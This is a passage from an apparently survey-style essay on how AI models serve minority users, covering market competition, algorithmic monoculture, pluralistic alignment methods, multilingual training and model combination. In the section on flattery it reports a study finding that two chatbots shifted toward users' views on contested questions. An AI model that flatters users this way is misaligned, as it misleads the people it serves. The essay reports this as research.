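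Language models differ from radio in ways that should help minorities. A station broadcasts one programme at a time, whereas a single model can answer in hundreds of languages, and improvements for one group can carry over to others. The market is also worldwide, so a scattered group can count as one large audience. For this reason, Waldfogel expected satellite and internet technology to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours'. The radio results are therefore most relevant to needs that overlap little with those of other users. Rules for addressing a Javanese elder are probably a better example than school science in Yoruba, which shares much of its content with school science in other languages.

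### How rival companies can serve a user whose aims they don't share

Fixed costs explain why a company may not give its model a skill. Even when a model has the knowledge a user needs, its developer may prefer to steer her towards something else. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can solve this second problem under certain conditions.

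The paper's example is a doctor who uses AI models from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs, so no model shares the doctor's aims exactly. But one company's gain from a prescription is another's loss, so if all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out and the average of the companies' preferences matches the doctor's.

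In one version of their theory, each company releases a model and can't change it afterwards. The user tries all the models, chooses the one that helps her most and acts on what she learns. Each company cares about what she does, even if she used a rival's model. The theory describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no company could do better by changing only its own model.

Let *u* be the value of an outcome to the user and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ its value to each of *k* companies. The main condition is that some set of weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative, and some constant *c* satisfy

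|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action the user could take and every state of the world. In words, a weighted combination of the companies' values is never further than ε from her own. Collina and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium, the user then does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, minus 2ε.

A small example shows why. Two companies and a user value options A and B as follows:

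| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Company 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of the companies | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| User | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Neither company has the user's values. Company 1 prefers B, and company 2 cares much more than she does about the difference between the options. Suppose she can't tell the options apart without advice, and both models steer her towards B. If she chose A instead, company 1 would lose 0.4 and company 2 would gain 0.8. The average change is a gain of 0.2, which is also what she would gain.

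An average can't rise unless at least one company gains. Company 2 therefore has a reason to release a model that helps her find A, and she has a reason to switch to it, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. The general proof uses the same reasoning to show that whenever the user does much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, at least one company would gain by offering her that model.

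Collina and colleagues tested whether such combinations exist. They gave a language model 100 versions of an instruction for judging ethical scenarios and compared its scores with those from the original instruction. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single version. In a similar test on average film ratings from real people, it had about 75% less. A plain average did worse than the best single version in the film test, so the weights matter. The user doesn't have to know the weights, because the theory relies on the companies' incentives, not on her calculations.

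We can learn little about minorities from these two tests, because the targets were an "everyday person" with common sense and the average film viewer. A third test used individual Americans' answers to the survey questions in OpinionQA. A weighted combination of nine models came closer to people's answers than the best single model. But the theorem depends on the largest error over all outcomes, and the tests measured average error, which can be low even if a combination is badly wrong on an outcome that matters to a user.

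### Needs that every company neglects

Competition can't help if all the companies agree with one another and disagree with the user. Suppose the example also has an option C, valued at 0.1 by company 1 and 0.3 by company 2. Both companies rank A above C, so any combination of their values with non-negative weights, plus any constant, must value A at least as highly as C. If the user values C at 0.9 and A at 0.7, no such combination ranks the options as she does.

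The theorem still applies, but it guarantees her no more than the value of A. Because every combination assigns A at least as much value as C, ε must be at least half the difference between C and A in her own values, or 0.1. The guarantee is the 0.9 she could get minus 2ε, which is at most 0.7, the value of A to her. Adding a hundred companies that rank A above C would not change this, but adding one developer that cared about C could. Differences in developers' priorities would help her, but Chalkidis found that the leading developers' broad goals are nearly the same.

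For the Javanese widow, A might be a letter in Indonesian and C a letter in polite Javanese (*krama*). The theory leaves out part of her problem because it assumes a company can offer the ideal model at no extra cost. In reality, a company that wanted to give her a *krama* letter would have to pay for Javanese text and raters, and might decide the gain was too small.

The number of competing companies can also affect whether any of them serves a minority. Suppose that 80 users want one kind of model and 20 want another, but the 20 will use the majority's model if they have to. Two companies each offer one model. If both models suit the majority, each company gets 50 users, and a company that switched to the minority's model would get only 20. If there were ten companies all serving the majority, each would have ten users, and one that switched would get 20.

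But more choice doesn't always help. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) analyses platforms that choose which model to offer and finds that a model that is slightly better for the largest group can take over the whole market. A new model that is strong for everyone can draw platforms away from more specialised ones and leave minority users worse off. Adding platforms doesn't reliably improve users' welfare or the variety of models on offer either.

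### Personal answers and public models

The theorem about competition covers one user, or many users with identical values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users whose values differ. The paper compares a personalised game, in which a company can treat each user differently, with an anonymous game, in which it must offer everyone the same model. In the terms used earlier, companies offer conditional models in the personalised game and uniform ones in the anonymous game.

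The weak condition for their results is that each company's interests are a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's values are close to a non-negative combination of the parts that concern her. The strong condition is that each company's interests are close to a non-negative combination of the users' values. This roughly means that no company wants any user to do badly and that every user matters to at least one company. It is enough for some group of the companies to meet these conditions.

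In the personalised game, the weak condition is enough to protect every user. A company can improve its offer to one person without changing what anyone else gets, so the argument about company 2 applies to each user separately. New users with unusual values don't weaken the protection of existing users.

The anonymous game can have very bad outcomes under the same weak condition. In one example, two users, Ana and Ben, each need the right answer to a question with 20 possible answers. A right answer is worth 1 to each of them, giving up is worth 0.1, and a blind guess is worth 0.05 on average. Both companies know the answer. Company 1 gains 0.25 if Ana gets it right and 0.75 if Ben gives up. Company 2 has the opposite interests.

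If both companies release models that reveal nothing, Ana and Ben give up, and each company gets 0.75. If one company revealed the answer, both users would see it and that company would get only 0.25, so neither has a reason to change. With personalised models, company 1 would tell Ana the answer and company 2 would tell Ben, and both users would get what they need.

The bad outcome in this example is possible but not inevitable. If both companies already revealed the answer, neither could hide it alone without losing users to the other. The strong condition rules out the bad outcome if one way of answering, such as telling users everything, is best for all of them. A single public model can also avoid the problem by asking users who they are and adapting, although this uses up part of the conversation.

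Collina and colleagues treat open-weights models as anonymous because everyone can download the same file, but they don't account for people modifying it afterwards. A Javanese group that fine-tunes the model no longer has the version released to everyone, so the result applies less broadly to open weights than it first appears to.

Personalisation also brings risks, as the experiments on adapted models show, and the guarantee may be weak for people whom companies care little about. In the personalised game, a user may fall short of the benchmark by up to

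2ε₁ + 2ε₂ × (sum over companies of *w*/λ)

Here ε₁ is the error in matching her values, and ε₂ is the error in splitting companies' interests into separate parts. The weight *w* is a company's share in the combination that matches her, and λ measures how much the company cares about what she does. If λ is tiny, even a small ε₂ can make the guarantee worthless. If ε₂ is zero, a tiny λ doesn't weaken the guarantee, but only because the theory assumes that a company will act on any gain, however small. In practice, a company with fixed costs won't act on a gain too small to cover them.

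The benchmark can also be low. It is the best a perfectly aligned provider could do using only the information the relevant companies share. If none of them has learned *krama*, the widow can reach the benchmark and still not get a usable letter.

Collina and colleagues checked their conditions on two of the surveys in OpinionQA, from 2017 and 2021. Demographic groups represented users, and language models represented companies. An answer's value to a group was the share of the group's members who chose it, and its value to a company was the probability that the company's model gave that answer. Combinations of models matched the groups better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match.

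Errors for the hardest groups to match were 5% to 20% above the average. Among political groups, the hardest was always people who called themselves very conservative. Among religious groups, it was Protestants in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 one. Among income groups in 2021, it was people earning $100,000 or more. Protestants and high earners are not small or powerless groups in the United States, so being hard for current models to match is a different problem from being poor or few in number.

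The strong condition was harder to meet. For each political group, the researchers found the model that gave it the most weight and calculated 1/λ, which multiplies the error in the anonymous game. With only one model, 1/λ for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models greatly reduced it. Religious groups needed four or five models, and Mormons and Jews relied heavily on particular models. This supports having a variety of models, since removing one could leave a small group with almost no coverage.

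The test can't show that a real market would protect these groups. The models weren't competing, and the researchers assumed that every company cares equally about every group. That assumption rules out the main reason to worry about small or poor groups.

### When everyone relies on the same system

A user whom one model fails can try another, but this won't help if the other model fails her too. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hiring and lending, under the name algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines the term as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The paper mentions the worry that all employers might reject the same applicants, but its own result is about the overall quality of decisions.

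In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm alone. Under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two make worse hires in total than if both had used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name from the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of ranking the applicants independently. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models, but the total can be high even if a few people lose out every time.

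Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often this happens to individuals:

*H* = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three services each fail 10% of users independently, one user in a thousand is failed by all three, and *H* is 1. If they run the same model and fail the same people, one user in ten is failed by all three, and *H* is 100. Each service succeeds for 90% of users in both cases, so their separate success rates don't show the difference.

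Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models to make several predictions about the same people, using German credit records and American census data. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even when their error rates were nearly identical. The effect almost disappeared when measured by racial group rather than by individual. Every model could therefore fail people with unusual combinations of needs without any standard comparison of groups revealing it.

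Sharing a base model had mixed effects. For image recognition, models that started from a shared base failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. For English text, failures overlapped most when developers kept the base fixed and trained only a small final layer, and less when they adjusted more of the base. Adaptations of one open-weights model therefore won't necessarily share all its failures, but light adaptation may leave more of them in common. These models were small by current standards, and newer ones may behave differently. Models from different companies already give similar answers to many open-ended requests, so monoculture can occur even with several suppliers.

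Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have overstated the danger of many decision-makers using the same algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use, and varying the algorithms only changes which ten. But if everyone who scores above a fixed threshold gets what they applied for, more people succeed when the algorithms vary. Asking a chatbot to write a letter is more like the threshold case, since one user getting a good letter doesn't prevent another from getting one. Hedden and Raghavan's objection is therefore weaker for chatbots than for hiring.

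Variety can also help people discover what works. If everyone picks whatever has done best so far, a good option with a few unlucky early results may never get another chance. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share their results are more likely to identify the best option between them than one group that shares everything. A company could make a similar mistake if it mistook low use of Javanese for low demand, when people were avoiding its model because the Javanese was bad.

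But a single system can match this if it combines the information that many separate decision-makers hold. In a simulation of hiring, Hedden and Raghavan gave one shared system all the initial information the separate firms had held. It chose better candidates than the separate firms did and was about as good at working out who the best candidates were. They doubt that this is always practical, because collecting everyone's information is expensive. With a single system, though, an auditor looking for discrimination has only one set of decisions to examine.

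### Whether users can compare, switch and pay

The guarantees from competition assume that users know how well each model would serve them. The widow can judge a *krama* letter because she speaks the language, but she may not be able to judge medical or legal advice. Ratings and price lists help only a little. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that prices per token don't reflect how much answer quality depends on the task. Public rankings mostly cover well-established tasks, so people with unusual needs must do more testing themselves. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes users understand and use the models perfectly, although one version allows for some mistakes.

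Software can make some of these comparisons for users. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how often people would prefer the answers from several methods to the answer from the model that is best on average. Sending each request to the model that suits the average user wins 54% of the time. Also considering the individual's tastes raises this to 65%. Telling a single model about those tastes wins 68% of the time, about as often as choosing among ten models. Users may therefore not need to switch models to get answers that suit their tastes.

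The same study warns that if people stay with one provider, the industry may concentrate on the model with the highest average appeal and neglect less common tastes. Its figures come from a statistical model of choices made by volunteers who compare chatbots for free. These volunteers probably have more time and desire to compare chatbots than most people do. The study also doesn't account for cost or delay.

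Ability to pay matters most for poor users, but the theory of competition leaves it out. In both papers by Collina and colleagues, companies care about what users do, and nobody pays for a model. A company that earns its money from subscriptions or advertising has less reason to compete for someone who can barely afford mobile data. She may be free to switch, but her leaving would cost the company little revenue.

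A service can be worth more to its users than it costs and still not make a profit. Siegelman and Waldfogel (2001), in *Race and radio*, describe this problem for radio programmes whose advertising revenue doesn't cover their costs, and expect it to be more common for small minorities. They also find evidence that policies promoting minority ownership of stations increased programming for minorities. Their results concern radio, but they suggest that changing who owns a service can increase provision for a neglected group even if the group doesn't grow.

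## Experiments that adapt one model to many groups

A developer may be able to serve a small group by training its existing model differently, or by giving it information about each user, instead of building a second model. This is plausible because people from different groups agree about much of what makes an answer good, so a model can learn that part from everyone and needs only a little extra data on how each group differs. Related languages also share words and grammar.

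Experiments since 2024 partly support this case. In some, a minority got much better results while the majority lost almost nothing. But most of these minorities were simulated, and when researchers described real groups to models, the models' responses often moved towards a stereotype.

### Training that protects the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their maximin rule, which favours whichever group is worst off, on Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to simulate 60 raters from two groups with different tastes. An algorithm sorted the raters by their choices and placed all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained and original models' answers to 50 requests.

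When a single reward model learned from ten times as many raters in one group as in the other, the trained model won 55.1% of comparisons judged by the larger group's taste and 45.1% judged by the smaller group's. Under the maximin rule, it won 57.5% and 60.0%. Part of this difference probably comes from the data, because the maximin model seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in both groups. With a single reward model trained on equal numbers, the win rates were 56.0% and 52.0%, so the maximin rule's gain for the second group falls to 8 points, or about four answers out of 50.

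The rule works less well when the minority is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment with film reviews and found that the minority's score fell as its share of the raters shrank. The minority needed a share of about 20% to do roughly as well as the majority. A tiny group supplies too few judgements to train a good reward model of its own.

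Mukherjee and colleagues instead let the groups share most of the reward model. They describe group *u*'s preferences as

θ*ᵤ* = **B***w*ᵤ

where **B** is a table of traits that people may care about, such as brevity, and *w*ᵤ is the weight that the group gives to each trait. The model learns **B** from everyone's ratings, so a small group's own ratings only have to determine its weights.

In their test, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both short and positive. When the minority supplied 1% of the ratings, its average score was 0.590 with the maximin method and 0.687 with the shared one, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the group's true preferences. On school mathematics, where the minority wanted the model to explain each step, the shared method did better when the minority supplied up to 10% of the ratings but worse at 15% and 20%,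 perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own. Mukherjee and colleagues judged both methods only by the minority's score, so these results don't show what the majority gave up.

Separate reward models can help a lot when tastes conflict. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, worse than guessing, while separate ones predicted 67.9%. With separate models, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 73.1% for the worst-served group and from 56.2% to 63.5% for the best-served group. The paper calls two of the groups minorities, but all three had 20 raters, so the result is about conflicting tastes more than group size. The researchers didn't train a language model on these rewards, and a developer who did would have to decide which reward model to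 use for which users.

The starting model may also favour the majority, so *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate ones for majority and minority users when it calculates the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Pooling feedback from many countries

Developers usually collect all their feedback in one place, but in federated training each group keeps its own data and sends only results to a central server. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested this approach with the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys, treating each country as a group. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, ranked the possible answers to a survey question by predicted popularity. A separate program for each country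 scored how well the ranking matched that country's views, and the server combined the scores into one reward.

Srewa and colleagues compared four ways for the server to combine the scores: taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose scores have been low so far. The table shows how well the trained model's rankings matched the countries' own, where 1 is a perfect match.

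| Rule for combining scores | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

In these figures, the adaptive rule had the best average, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The rule that follows the lowest score, a version of maximin, helped that country least. The differences are small. Srewa and colleagues nonetheless recommend the adaptive rule and describe it as the best protection for the worst-served group. They acknowledge that the surveys may be an easy case because countries' views don't conflict sharply.

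The model's input doesn't include the country it is answering for, so it is still a uniform model and has to use one ranking that suits everybody fairly well. Countries are also coarse groups. If Indonesia counts as one group, a Javanese widow's views are only a tiny part of the national average.

### Asking the people whom a model misjudges

Human judgements are expensive, so some developers let a model guess what users would prefer and pay people to judge only some of the answers. The guesses are worse for some people than for others, which makes it important whom the developer asks. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose giving each possible question to a person a priority of roughly

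priority = *s* × *w* × (*U* + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here *s* is the error that the person's answer would probably remove, *w* is the importance the developer gives that person, and *U* is how accurately the data already represent them, with a maximum of 1. The developer also chooses ρ. At ρ = 1 the last factor has no effect, and lower values favour people the data represent badly. At ρ = −5, someone with a *U* of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with 0.87, if *s* and *w* are the same.

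Ding and colleagues tested this on invented users from several world regions and revealed the correct preference for 20% of comparisons. Among the African users, choosing comparisons at random gave an average *U* of 0.855, and 0.818 for the worst-represented tenth. Their method, with equal weights and ρ = 1, raised these to 0.904 and 0.875. They then doubled the importance of a randomly chosen tenth of users and set ρ to −5. *U* for that tenth rose from 0.904 to 0.944, while the overall average fell by 0.001 and the figure for the worst-represented tenth fell by 0.004.

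These priorities made little difference once Ding and colleagues had trained a model on the data. They compared four settings in two regions, and no score for users in the training data varied by more than 0.13 percentage points. Choosing informative questions mattered more. With a fifth of the correct preferences, their method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from having all of them.

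The method may still miss the most neglected users, because it estimates *s* by comparing a small model's predictions with those of three other models. If all four are confidently wrong about what a Javanese elder finds polite, the estimated error is close to zero and nobody asks her. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because its "correct" preferences were also synthetic. Thirteen people ranked some of the final answers, but they judged how well the answers suited an invented user, not themselves.

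### Learned profiles and memory

A conditional model can avoid these compromises if it has enough information about the user. Personalised reward models, for example, use a person's past choices to predict which answer that person would prefer. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested three existing versions and found that all of them predicted rare preferences less accurately than common ones. Most of the training data comes from people with common tastes, so the models learn those tastes best.

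Zhao and colleagues first train a specialist reward model for each group, then train one model to imitate the right specialist on each example. The final model receives a code for the user and some of the user's past choices, so the developer needs to know people's groups only during training. The table shows the percentage of choices that different reward models predicted correctly on two test sets, PersonalLLM and DSP.

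| Reward model | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Best of the three personalised models | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| More weight on minority examples | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

This is some of the best evidence for a single model. On DSP, accuracy for the minority more than doubled compared with the standard reward model, while accuracy for the majority fell by less than a tenth of a point. Giving minority examples more weight achieved most of the same gain, but it lowered the majority's accuracy on DSP by about two points. These figures measure how well a reward model predicts choices, not how well a chatbot answers.

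A chatbot can also learn about users by storing memories of earlier conversations. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to decide what to remember, using general rules and rules specific to each user. In a test with 20 invented users, the user-specific rules helped people with stable preferences more than people whose preferences changed often. The researchers suggest this is because people in the second group share the problem of outdated memories, which the general rules already address.

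Memory helps only people who have used the chatbot before. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the question of whether personalisation is tailored too closely to frequent users. If so, people who can afford little mobile data would gain the least.

### Group labels and stereotypes

The simplest way to adapt a model is to tell it which group the user belongs to. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether this makes models reflect a group's real members. They took English texts that people had already rated for how offensive, polite or intimate they were, and asked 23 open-weights models to rate the same texts, first without a profile and then as a member of a named group. They compared the ratings using the same measure of agreement as the OpinionQA study, on which 1 is a perfect match.

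Without a profile, the models generally agreed most with white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile brought base models closer to every group. In models trained to follow instructions, a profile improved agreement with white raters and men but reduced it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. Agreement fell most on ratings of offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. Larger models responded no better to profiles than smaller ones.

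The models' ratings seem to reflect stereotypes about who takes offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were 0.003 above the average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters rated emails as less polite than the average rater did, but an Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite.

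On average, only about six people had judged each text, so the figures for any one group are imprecise, but the overall pattern held when Occhipinti and colleagues checked it in other ways. The experiment measured how well models imitate a group, not how well they help its members. A model could misjudge what Javanese widows find offensive and still write one of them a good letter in *krama*.

Models may contain better information about groups than their answers suggest. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, using American opinion surveys. Groups with similar opinions tended to have similar representations inside the model (correlation up to 0.63), though the match was weakest for combinations of race and religion. But replacing a person's whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

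Robbani trained a simple program to read one component of the model directly, and the program's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the surveys than the model's own answers. The predictions were better on average, but they rarely put the groups in the right order on a particular question. Better training might therefore make models reflect groups more accurately, but it would not replace asking the groups' members.

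Developers can also fine-tune a model on text written by a group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) suggests that this may give more stable and representative answers than prompts, which often fail to make answers representative. It describes OpinionGPT, a project that used Reddit posts to adapt a model to people of different ages, genders, regions and political views. However, people who post on Reddit aren't typical of their groups, and a group that rarely writes online would supply little text.

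### Flattery, privacy and knowing what to ask

A model that adapts to its users may also tell them what they want to hear. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model can express a wide range of views across all its users while each user hears only their own. In a small test, they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models, tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons.

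Personalisation also requires personal information. Occhipinti and colleagues cite studies in which people's past judgements or stated values predicted their new judgements better than demographic labels did. A developer that wants to avoid stereotypes may therefore need more intimate data than a label. Members of small groups are easier to identify from such data, and a leak could endanger someone whose data reveal a religion or relationship that their country outlaws.

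Federated training only partly solves this problem. Someone in each group still has to store the raw data, and a conditional model needs a user's information to adapt to her.

Users who don't want a profile can state their needs each time, if they know what to ask for. The widow knows she wants *krama*, but a poor student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask about it. A chatbot could help by asking, for example, who will read the letter or what the student's family earns, and then deleting the answer.

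### Simulated users and the developer's choices

Simulated raters are cheap, and researchers know exactly what they prefer, so it is easy to check whether a method works. But they are a poor substitute for underrepresented people. Many simulated groups differ in a single obvious way, such as wanting shorter answers, while real groups can differ in ways that depend on the situation. A Javanese speaker might want a message to an uncle written in formal *krama* and a message to a friend in everyday Javanese.

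Occhipinti and colleagues' results also suggest that if a model imitating a minority group exaggerates the group's views, training a second model to produce answers that the imitation rates highly could make the second model serve real members worse, even as its test scores rise. The researchers would need to test the second model with real members to find out whether this happens.

The developer also makes the most important choices in all these methods, deciding whether to group people by country, age or taste, and how much the worst-off group should count. Ding and colleagues make this choice explicit with *w* and ρ, which at least lets outsiders argue about it. A developer could set such numbers through a public consultation, but in these experiments the researchers set them.

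### How languages compete and help one another

The methods above change which answers a model tends to give, so they can't help much if it has never learned the user's language. Training a model on more languages can help at first, because languages share words, grammar and facts about the world. But the languages also have to share a limited number of weights, and beyond some point adding more makes the model worse at each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality.

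Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied it in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They predict a model's error in a language with the formula

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the effective amount of text. *E* is the error that would remain in a perfect model, and *A*, *B*, α and β are numbers estimated from the experiments. To calculate *D*, the researchers add text in other languages to the text in the language itself, with each source weighted by how much it helps. Text that the model has already seen counts for less, so repeating a small collection brings diminishing returns, as it did for Hindi and Swahili. In runs with several languages, the formula explained 98% of the variation in error. Without the text in other languages, it explained only 70%.

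Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on pairs of languages to see which languages help each other, and estimated the effect for the pairs they didn't train. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Close relatives such as Indonesian and Malay also helped each other. On their scale, 0 means a second language neither helps nor hurts. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the languages in a typical pair interfered with each other. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

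The harm from adding languages was smaller in larger models. The leading models are probably far larger than any in this study, which may help explain why they now perform nearly as well in Yoruba as in English. Small, cheap models have less capacity, which fits the larger gaps between languages that Anthropic reports for Haiku.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concludes that the curse of multilinguality probably comes from models' limited capacity and from giving too much weight to languages with poor-quality text, not simply from adding languages. Cleaning up the text for a small language could therefore help more than removing other languages from the model.

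Separate training can also reduce the competition. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which Blevins and colleagues trained separate expert models for different languages. These did better than jointly trained models across 16 languages. This supports using several models, at least when each has limited capacity.

Javanese is related to Indonesian, and people now usually write both in the Latin alphabet, so a shared model can probably learn some Javanese grammar and vocabulary from Indonesian text. But *krama*, the formal register of Javanese, has many words of its own that Indonesian text can't supply, so someone would still have to collect examples of it.

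### Adding skills without losing old ones

A developer that obtained such examples after training the model would naturally fine-tune it on them. This risks catastrophic forgetting, because different skills can depend on the same weights. The weights that help the model write Javanese may also help it do arithmetic. Fine-tuning adjusts them to reduce errors on the new examples, and if those examples contain no arithmetic, nothing in the training stops the model from getting worse at it.

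Developers can mix some of the old examples into the new training or penalise large changes to the weights. Zhao and colleagues use a similar safeguard. They start with a reward model specialised in a minority's preferences, then train it on examples for every group, including the majority.

Another option is a small add-on module, often called an adapter. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains only the module. In a common design, the model uses

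*W* + *PQ*

in place of a table of weights *W*, where *P* is a tall, narrow table and *Q* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *P* 16 columns wide and *Q* 16 rows high, the module contains about 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

Removing the module restores the original model exactly, so no old skills are permanently lost. But while the module is on, it affects every answer, and the model may do worse at tasks the new examples didn't cover. A developer can limit this by using the Javanese module only for Javanese requests, which requires a reliable way to recognise them. A small module also has limited room for new knowledge, so it may be enough to change a model's tone but is less likely to teach *krama* to a model that has seen hardly any.

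A company could also let a Javanese university train such a module and decide when to update it. This would give Javanese speakers control over part of the system without needing their own base model.

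## Experiments that combine models from many contributors

In a combined system, separate groups train whole models or large parts of one, whereas an add-on module gives a community one small part of a company's model. In experiments, combinations of small models have beaten a much larger model from 2024 on standard tests, and results improved when the contributors came from different institutions and countries. But researchers trained nearly all the models, so we can learn little from these experiments about whether combined systems serve underrepresented users better or give them more control.

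### Four levels of combination

In their position paper, Feng and colleagues sort the methods into four levels, according to what the models share with one another.

At the first level, software chooses a model. A router reads the question and sends it to the model that seems most suitable, before any model has answered. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and the software passes the question to a larger model only if the answer looks poor. A cascade could fail the widow in Central Java if the program that checks the answers can't tell a polite Javanese letter from a rude one.

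At the second level, models exchange text. They can divide up a task, criticise each other's drafts or debate. Often one of them writes the final answer. This works with closed models, and people can read the messages. But one model's mistake can spread to the others, and running many models is expensive.

At the third level, software averages or multiplies the probabilities that several models give to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one. It can also make a token less likely when a particular model, such as one trained to be toxic, gives it a high probability. The software needs access to the probabilities, which not every company provides, and the simplest methods work only if the models divide text into the same tokens.

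At the fourth level, developers combine weights. They can merge several models into one, for example by averaging their weights, or place separately trained parts in a larger model, with a small router that picks parts for each token. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the models that went into it, but tracing a skill to its contributor is hard. Contributors have to share their weights, and merging usually requires models with the same design.

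*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these ideas, and was led by Shangbin Feng, who was also the position paper's lead author. It compared 14 methods from three of the levels, leaving out next-word probabilities. For some of these methods, the table's first column of figures shows how many times the method runs a model to answer one question, and the second shows the measured time per question with a smaller pool.

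| Method | Model runs per question, 32 models | Seconds per question, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by written descriptions of the models | 2 | 2.1 |
| Ranking all the answers and fusing the best | 34 | 9.0 |
| Models revising their answers after reading the others' | 65 | 20.3 |
| Merging weights | 1 | 2.8 |

A merged model used about 1/76 of the computation per question that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need. Fusing and revising used more than ten times as much as Llama would. A charity serving poor users could therefore probably afford merging or routing, but not a discussion among 32 models. These figures exclude the computation contributors had already used for training.

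### How a combining rule can outvote a minority

The choice of method also affects whose answer the user gets. Suppose that two general models and one made by a Javanese group must choose between a local answer, such as opening a letter in *krama*, and a general one. Each general model gives the local answer a probability of 0.2, and the community's model gives it 0.9. The average is

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.43

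so the general answer is more likely. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036 for the local answer and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 for the general one. Rescaled to add up to 1, the local answer's probability is

0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 0.36

Both rules select the general answer, even though the community's model, which captures the custom, gives the local answer a probability of 0.9. A router that sends the question to that model keeps the local answer at that probability.

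Averaging especially limits the influence of a lone expert model. Even if the community's model were certain of the local answer, averaging would give that answer a probability of only 0.47. Multiplying would give it 0.86 if the community's model assigned it 0.99, but a model that was confidently wrong would have the same influence. Adding more general models makes both rules worse for the minority. With nine general models, averaging gives the local answer a probability of 0.27, and multiplying gives it about 0.00003.

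An organiser could make the local answer more likely than the general one by giving the community's model over 43% of the weight in the average, instead of a third. But the organiser would have to know which questions call for this, and a router would also have to identify them. If the router picks the community's model for only a third of such questions and a general model for the rest, the local answer's overall chance is 0.43, the same as under averaging with a one-third weight. Combining models can therefore override a minority's answer, much as pooling raters' preferences does.

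### Modular Pluralism

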